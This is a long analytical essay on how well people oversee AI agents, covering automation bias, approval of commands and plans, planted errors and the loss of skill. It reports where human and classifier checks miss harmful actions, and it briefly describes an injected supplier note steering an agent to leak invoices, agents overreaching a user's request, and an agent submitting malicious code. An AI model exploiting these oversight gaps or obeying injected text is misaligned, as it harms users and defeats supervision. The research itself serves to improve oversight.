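An approval step relies on somebody noticing the bad action among the good ones. An accounts clerk who approves three hundred payments a day, for example, has to spot the one that goes to a fraudster. Research on cockpit automation identified two habits that make this harder, and newer studies suggest that people who supervise AI agents have them too.

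Automation complacency means checking less, as the retailer's employee might have done by the thirtieth identical batch of deletions. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, instead of looking at the other evidence. For example, a clerk might see that the supplier's bank details have just changed but pay anyway because the agent labelled the payment routine. The two often occur together, since a clerk who trusts the agent's label has little reason to open the invoice.

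Both habits arise because people focus their attention where they expect to find errors. Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds. If one payment in twenty is wrong, the clerk finds an error every ten minutes on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, finding each error takes more than eight hours. Every correct payment is also evidence that the next one will be correct, so it is fairly reasonable for the clerk to check less carefully, but the clerk may then miss the rare payment that is wrong.

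A more reliable agent can therefore be the better choice even if its supervisor is less attentive. In an invented example, one agent gets 50 payments in every thousand wrong and a clerk catches 60% of the errors, so 20 bad payments get through. Another agent gets one payment in every thousand wrong and its clerk catches 5% of the errors, so about one bad payment per thousand gets through. However, the second clerk stops only one bad payment for every 20,000 payments made, compared with 30 per thousand for the first.

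### The cockpit experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine switched.

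The experiment compared machines with constant and changing reliability, not high and low reliability, so it suggests that people check a machine less once it becomes predictable. When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. A developer who approves commands while programming resembles the participants who were also flying the aircraft. A clerk who only approves payments might do better, although the experiment's half-hour sessions were much shorter than a working day.

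Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured automation bias in an experiment published in 1999. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

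Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although their own instruments contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the instruments were always accurate. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Evidently, people can fail to check for a machine's mistakes even when they know it makes them.

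Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid helped on ordinary events more than it hurt on the rest. Whether it is worth using also depends on which events people get wrong, which the average doesn't show, because one missed engine fire would outweigh five more correct gauge readings.

A follow-up tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they must verify the aid's instructions and taught others about automation bias. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither the second person, the training nor the reminder reduced the number of missed events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did find that teaching people about the bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions. That difference makes sense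 because people have nothing to check when the aid stays silent. The results suggest that requiring overseers to stay aware of automation bias, as the EU AI Act does, will give some protection against bad advice but little against missing alarms.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. They concluded that both affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The result on wrong instructions is a partial exception to the last point.

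### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic ran a fairly direct test with a coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier that checks commands in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

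Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The gap may reflect complacency building up, or those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the beginning. The 17% is arguably the worse result, because long sessions cannot explain why about five out of six people approved a dangerous command near the start.

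The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that it allowed. Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than six. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the testers were worse at catching the commands that the classifier also missed.

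The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. A developer has more reason to read a command that would wipe their company's live database. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is the other mistake a reviewer can make. Anthropic was testing its own product just before making it the default. Willison pointed out that the classifier still missed 11%, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

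Anthropic also says that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though they are much more willing to reject a plan. The approval rate is equally weak evidence of carelessness and of satisfaction. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, not from growing trust.

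Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. An AI model judged how explicitly the user had asked for each action and graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

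These users had their own projects at stake, but they also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, so the gap across all sessions could be larger or smaller if the software flagged one kind of session more readily. Manual mode also still applies users' own allow-rules, so some of the harmful commands may have run without a prompt because of loose rules rather than inattention.

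### Checks that could not find the error

In Anthropic's test, the danger was visible on the screen, but people often have to look for it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how they look. Thirty-six participants with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants were accepting finished code rather than approving single commands, so the study most closely resembles approval at the end of a job.

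They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Laziness explains little of this, because participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example might not. Participants produced evidence that revealed the error in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at it and did not realize what it meant.

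Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Results varied even more with the defect than with skill. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the average of 39% could easily have been quite different with other tasks.

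Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that is typical, a single success is enough to make people less careful. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. In the study as a whole, people fixed about as many silent defects before meeting a visible failure as after it. Feedback may have helped more than visible failures did. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could account for part of the rise.

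### Detection when errors are common

People sometimes stop dangerous actions. In July 2026, a human maintainer refused malicious code from an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One success doesn't give a detection rate, but two experiments do, and their results are more favorable to human approval than Anthropic's.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Some of what they allowed may have been welcome, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant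 call the airport and confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge twelve requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of those.

| Study | How common the errors were | What people had to notice | Errors caught |
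|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | An action outside the task, described in plain words | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 requests | A breach of instructions, often visible only in earlier steps | 45.0% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible failures | A subtle defect in finished code | 39.4% |
| Anthropic | 1 command in a session | A clearly dangerous command | 13.6% |

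Anthropic's testers caught the smallest share, although their command was meant to be obvious. This would fit the idea that people pay less attention when they expect fewer errors, but the table cannot prove it because the four studies also differ in their participants, tasks and stakes. Still, anyone who cites the higher rates to defend approval needs to know how often reviewers at work meet harmful requests. If that is much less than half the time, they will probably catch a smaller share than these volunteers did.

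### Asking less often

If long runs of harmless requests wear people down, one remedy is to send them fewer. The pressure on reviewers is growing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median increase in the amount of code that regular contributors submitted was 183%, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to add.

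Yan tested two ways of reducing requests. In the first, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about all 18 actions. In the second, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

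That last figure excludes people who had chosen "never" and so did not see a request. The rule-setting group still blocked only about 40% of all overreaching actions. Some of its members joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Neither result rules out that making fewer requests would help. The people who approved all 18 actions needed less than two and a half minutes in total, which left little time for the fatigue that fewer requests would relieve. But the results are evidence against the idea that people will treat a request as a warning just because it is rare. The prompts described each action neutrally and gave no reason for the referral. A prompt that explained why the software had stopped this payment and not the other 290 might have more effect.

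### Planting errors

Airport security screeners have the same problem, because almost no bag contains a weapon. Some X-ray machines therefore insert images of weapons into pictures of harmless bags, and the screener learns afterwards which weapons were fake. A company could similarly mix six fake payments into the clerk's three hundred and set the payment software never to send the fake ones.

Planted errors could help by making errors common enough that looking for them is worthwhile again. The 1993 experiment offers some support, since people watched a machine more closely when its reliability varied. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a visible failure seemed to make people more attentive for only one task, so planted errors might have to be frequent to work as reminders. The improvement after feedback is more encouraging, and telling the clerk about each planted error they missed would provide that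 kind of feedback.

Planted fakes would also measure the clerk's detection rate, which a log of approvals can't do. If the company plants six a day, or thirty a week, and the clerk catches half of them, it can estimate the true rate to within about 18 percentage points after one week and 9 after four. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors for this purpose in a programming tool for students. The tool suggested one line of code at a time, and some suggestions were designed not to fit what the student was trying to do. A student who accepted one of these failed the attention check. This shows how to measure attention, but not that the checks improve it.

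The estimate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Given the range from 8% to 75% among silent defects, a clerk who spots every fake account number may still miss most padded invoices. Reviewers may also learn what the fakes look like. And each fake takes time the clerk could have spent on a real payment, which is time poorly spent if the company never changes anything in response to the measured detection rate.

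### Showing what an action would do

Even an alert reviewer can miss an error if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, so nobody was reviewing, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

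Hossain and colleagues tested better information directly. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and it then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine by itself. Each of four groups saw a different amount of information:

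| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

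The summary described what the attachment contained and where it would go, without calling it a violation. It came from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, so a misled agent could not describe the file as harmless. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Whether summarising them helped further is uncertain, because the statistical range for its effect on bad approvals runs from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. The researchers also did not register their analysis in advance.

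Of the three remedies, independent information has the best direct evidence, but it makes reviews take longer. At these speeds, three hundred approvals would take the clerk about an hour and twenty minutes with the short description and two and three-quarter hours with the summary. Reviewers also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. A company might therefore reserve the full display for actions that are hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, which would at least help people decide where to spend their time.

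The summary's accuracy also depends on the software that produces it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let the monitor block actions by itself, the share of harmful effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Software that can show a reviewer the problem can often stop the action without the reviewer. A reviewer is therefore most useful when the software can establish the facts but not whether the user would object to them.

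### The study that would settle the question

None of these experiments tested how well experienced people guard their own work over weeks against errors as rare as real ones. A large software company could test this by randomly assigning its developers to one of four arrangements: approving every command from an ordinary prompt, approving every command with an independent summary of its effects, approving only the commands a classifier refers to them, or leaving every decision to the classifier. About once every five hundred commands, the software would insert a harmful command that fitted the project, and would block it if neither the developer nor the classifier did.

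The researchers would need about 200 harmful commands in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 14% from one of 25%. Fifty developers who each saw one a week would provide that many in a month, but a hundred would be safer because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. The researchers would also have to record the harmless commands that people refused, the time they spent, and the errors that nobody had planted. A fifth group could receive feedback after every planted command, to test whether this helps keep people alert or only measures how alert they are.

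If developers protecting their own work stopped half of the harmful commands, Anthropic's 13.6% would mostly be due to the artificial setting of its test, and routine approval would be more useful than people now think. If they stopped as few as the paid testers did, and added as little to what the classifier catches, a company could no longer count routine approval as a safeguard. It would do better to have people review only the few actions they have the time and information to investigate.

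## Do people judge plans better than single actions?

Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so one possible remedy is to give people fewer, larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approval of each action is already showing strain, and it lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative. But reviewing plans helps only if people judge them better than single actions, because approving a bad plan in effect approves every bad command that follows from it.

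In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. This suggests that people engage more with plans, since they reject too many to be approving them by reflex.

It is much weaker evidence that they judge plans well, because Anthropic did not report whether the rejected plans were bad or whether users caught the bad ones. If 40 of every 100 plans had a serious flaw, users who rejected 39 might have caught nearly all the flawed plans or missed all of them. A user may also reject a safe plan because reading it reminded them of another requirement.

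A plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of decisions, and a plan contains 16 of them. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real decisions in a plan are not independent, but people could still object to plans more often than to single actions without reviewing them more carefully.

### An experiment with planning and execution

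The most direct test is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps, while others had to accept the plan as it was. The study also varied whether participants could approve, comment on or replace each action, or had to accept whatever the assistant did. Combining these options produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

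Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 and recorded whether the final result was right. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

| Task | Plan quality before editing | Plan quality after editing | Success: no involvement | Success: planning only | Success: execution only | Success: both |
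|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

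Editing improved the worst plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.35, but made all three perfect plans worse. Checking the actions raised success on the trip to Japan from about 5% to about 23%. Neither editing plans nor checking actions consistently raised success across the six tasks. People who worked on the plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who checked actions reported more effort. Each group also became less confident about the stage it took part in.

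The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among people who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans and the same share trusted the correct ones, so their answers did not separate good plans from bad. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the flawed plan for repaying the credit card usually worked. But the currency plan never worked unless somebody edited it, and at least 80% of these people trusted it too. One participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine". The researchers suspect that the plans were convincing because they were tidily structured and covered most of what the task required.

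The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared. Current agents write much better plans, so people have fewer flaws to fix but more good plans that they could make worse. The study also set every goal in advance, as the capture-the-flag experiments did, so it didn't test how well people choose between goals.

### Plan errors and execution errors

The currency task failed because of an error in the plan. The user had asked the assistant to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into its second main step. Since the assistant could take only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Anyone who remembered that rule from the tutorial could see the problem before any money moved, and could fix it by splitting the step. People who joined only at the execution stage had no way to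 add the missing action, which is why none of them succeeded. (The flaw is also a poor test of judgement, because a person could know a great deal about currency and still forget how the software reads a plan.)

The plan for the trip to Japan correctly told the assistant to draw up itineraries, have one selected and then book hotels. The error came in execution, when the assistant selected route 1, although only route 2 matched the request, and booked hotels for the wrong route. Reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command. But even among people who checked each action, more than three quarters still ended up with the wrong trip.

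Across the whole experiment, about a third of the runs with a perfect plan failed (235 of 717). In nearly half of these failures the assistant put a wrong value into a command, and in nearly half it failed to produce a valid command. At least 100 of the failures came from the Japan trip task, so other tasks might have given a much lower rate.

Some errors fall between the two kinds. The false dates in the retailer's database cause harm only when the plan is carried out, but the plan could include a rule for doubtful records that might still catch them.

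### Planning together with an agent

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research system built around joint planning. Its agent browses the web, writes code and handles files. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then writes a plan as a short list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit, comment on or send back. The agent doesn't carry out any steps until the user accepts the plan, and if the plan fails partway through, it proposes a new one for approval. The system separately asks the user before actions that may be irreversible. Users can write any step in their own words, whereas operators using Miller's playbook filled in a plan from a fixed library.

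Mozannar and colleagues expected joint planning to clear up misunderstandings early and to bring in what the user knows. Suppose a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon. If the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger, they can change that step in seconds. Another AI model checking the plan's logic might have found nothing wrong, because the plan was reasonable.

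In a test on 162 questions from the GAIA benchmark, help from a simulated user raised the agent's success rate from 30.3% to 51.9%. The simulated user was a language model that had a human-written plan for every question. It also helped when the agent got stuck, and answered the question itself when the agent gave no answer. The result shows how much an agent can gain from good outside information, but not whether people would supply that information or notice a flawed plan.

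Mozannar and colleagues also watched twelve people use the system. Participants often edited the plans, but usually to add their own preferences. This is one reason to doubt that most of the 39% of plans rejected in Claude Code were bad. One participant admitted being "quite lenient on the plans" because they lacked a clear idea of what the system could do.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report how often such sessions went wrong. The two papers share tasks and quotations, so their twelve participants are probably the same people. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, although participants could edit the plan and watch the agent work. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child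 and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the ticket price, and only two people noticed.

These are errors in carrying out a good plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observe that many of an agent's assumptions arise at points nobody can predict while planning, and that asking the user about each one would be overwhelming.

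Their second study suggests that a sensible plan can even make such errors harder to catch. Twelve people judged finished answers using different kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The gap could partly reflect easier questions, because each kind of summary came with different tasks, and each percentage rests on about two dozen judgements.

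A third study used answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, and added the list of requirements and assumptions to the system's ordinary record of its steps. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the list and the same number without it. But when they missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it.

### Dividing attention between the plan and the screen

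If plans hide execution errors, a supervisor could read the plan and also watch the agent carry it out. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people doing roughly this. A dark pattern is a web design that manipulates visitors, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone on mock websites and supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, carrying out eight tasks. One panel showed the agent's plan as text and the other showed its actions on the page. Participants approved an action by letting the recording run and refused it by skipping ahead.

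On ten of the 16 designs, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone did. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. With pre-ticked boxes, for example, supervisors avoided it 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Only about a dozen people faced each design in each condition, so the percentages for individual designs are rough.

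Part of the supervised teams' success came from the agent itself. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The supervised teams did almost perfectly on those eleven, and nearly all their failures came on the five where Operator asked. When a site misleadingly implied that visitors had to register, only 25% of supervisors avoided giving up unnecessary personal data.

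Supervisors also missed things because of where they were looking. Eight described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Some relied on the plan alone, where a pre-ticked box would not appear. Tang and colleagues did not compare people who saw only the plan with people who saw only the actions, so we can't tell from the study which panel was more useful.

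At work, many people may not watch their agents at all. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored their agents in real time and talked most about reviewing the results afterwards. For them, an execution error that the plan didn't reveal would come to light only in the finished work, if at all. Reviewing finished work well takes time. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

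### Comparing the two levels fairly

Yan's experiment comes closest to comparing the levels directly. People who set rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. But when the rule-setters chose "allow" or "never" instead of "ask", their rules blocked 31 of 46 overreaching actions (67%), whereas they refused only a third of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This is weak evidence for deciding early, because participants chose which matters to settle in advance and may have picked the ones they felt sure about. They were also setting limits, not judging plans.

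A fair test would give comparable people the same errors and vary only what they review. One group would approve the plan and then leave the agent alone, another would approve each action without seeing a plan, and a third would do both. All three groups would have the same total time. Each person would handle twelve tasks from their own line of work with a current agent. Four tasks would have a flawed plan, four would have a sound plan and one harmful action, and four would have no error, so that the test could also measure the damage from needless changes. The flawed plans should include some with an unsuitable aim, which He and colleagues did not test.

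Each group would need to encounter about 160 errors of each kind for the study to distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 45%. Forty people per group would encounter that many, though sixty would be safer. Besides counting detections, the study would also need to measure how good the intervention was, how long it took, how much mental effort it required and whether the person recovered the situation, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends for tests of oversight.

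Even with clear results, a company would need to know what share of its agents' errors begin in the plan before it could choose between reviewing plans and approving actions. Suppose plan reviewers caught 60% of plan errors and 5% of execution errors, while action reviewers caught 15% and 25%. If all errors were equally harmful, reviewing plans would prevent more harm whenever more than about 31% of errors began in the plan. The real share can't be estimated from He and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers deliberately included three tasks with flawed plans among the six. A company would have to trace its own agents' past failures to the step where each one began.

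## Can people who no longer do the work still supervise it?

Reviewing a plan or a command takes knowledge that people mostly gain by doing the work. An engineer who has spent years cleaning up databases would probably recognise the retailer's false dates at a glance. If an agent takes over the cleaning, that engineer may forget how to spot such errors, and a newcomer may never learn. The case for moving people up the hierarchy is weaker if they then lose the knowledge they need there.

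### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that it does fade. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already. The situation calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average.
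3. Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. That operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control.
4. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
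5. The operator lacks a current picture of the plant. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has to act on very little information.

Automation takes away the easy parts of the job and makes the hard parts harder. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of their former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

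Having the operator only watch doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Only part of the argument applies fully to AI agents. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in the air, but a retailer can stop its agent halfway through a database clean-up and spend a day finding out what happened. In much office work, it therefore matters less if supervisors don't know the current state of the task. But losing skill and knowledge matters just as much, because an extra day is little help to someone who no longer knows what to look for.

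### Losing track of the task

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of taking over from a machine. People made decisions in a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that applies specialists' rules, and the experiment varied how much control they kept. Then the expert system failed and they had to decide alone.

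People who had lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people shifted from active to passive processing, taking in less when they watched a decision than when they made it.

The participants were students doing a laboratory task, so they had little long-practised skill to lose. The experiment therefore supports the last step of Bainbridge's argument, that supervisors lack a picture of the current situation, but hardly tests the steps about skill and knowledge. Supervisors who have lost track of the situation need time and good records to catch up, while those who have lost the skill need practice.

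### Eighteen experiments compared

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. Its main finding was that more automation helps while the machine works, but hurts more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

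| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

A rank correlation compares two orderings. Suppose an experiment tests three versions of a machine. For each pair of versions, the researchers check whether people did better or worse with the more automated one. The score is +1 if people did better in all three pairs and −1 if they did worse in all three. If they did better in two pairs and worse in one, the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. A difference that is not statistically significant counts as a tie.

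The averages therefore show how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were, so a score of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse. The evidence on failures is also fairly limited. Five of the nine experiments found that people did worse after a breakdown if they had had more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found the opposite. Awareness fell in five of eleven experiments and rose in two. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported one of those two, so even Endsley's own experiments had mixed results.

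The harms were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six tested people after a breakdown, so the −0.90 could easily change with more data. Still, a plausible explanation is that someone who has to choose an action must first work out what is going on, and people remember what they have worked out themselves.

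None of these experiments compared the three placements, but the line between analysing and choosing runs through all of them:

- **Action level.** A person who chooses and carries out each step with the help of the agent's analysis stays on the safer side. A person who approves steps that the agent has chosen is already on the other side, although companies often add approval to keep someone in the loop.
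- **Constraint level.** The person chooses no individual actions while the agent runs, and should expect trouble taking over. A limit is therefore safer if it stops the agent in a harmless state than if it hands a half-finished job to a person.
- **Policy level.** The person goes on choosing aims and plans and so keeps up that ability, but knows as little about the current steps as someone who only sets limits. If the agent also drafts the plans, the person has stopped choosing there too.

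### Nuclear plant operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that the trade-off exists in complex professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. According to their table, only one of those four tested people after a breakdown, and it found no effect among air traffic controllers. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about professionals, although a single experiment can't show that they are immune.

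Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed four studies from nuclear plant simulators, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe:

- In 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases and had experts examine them, but concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.
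- In 1998, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the plant's automatic devices did. By changing the formula, they could get almost any ranking.
- In an experiment in 2002 on automated operating procedures, more automation made routine work more efficient. It had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.
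- In another experiment that year, licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with four different degrees of automation.

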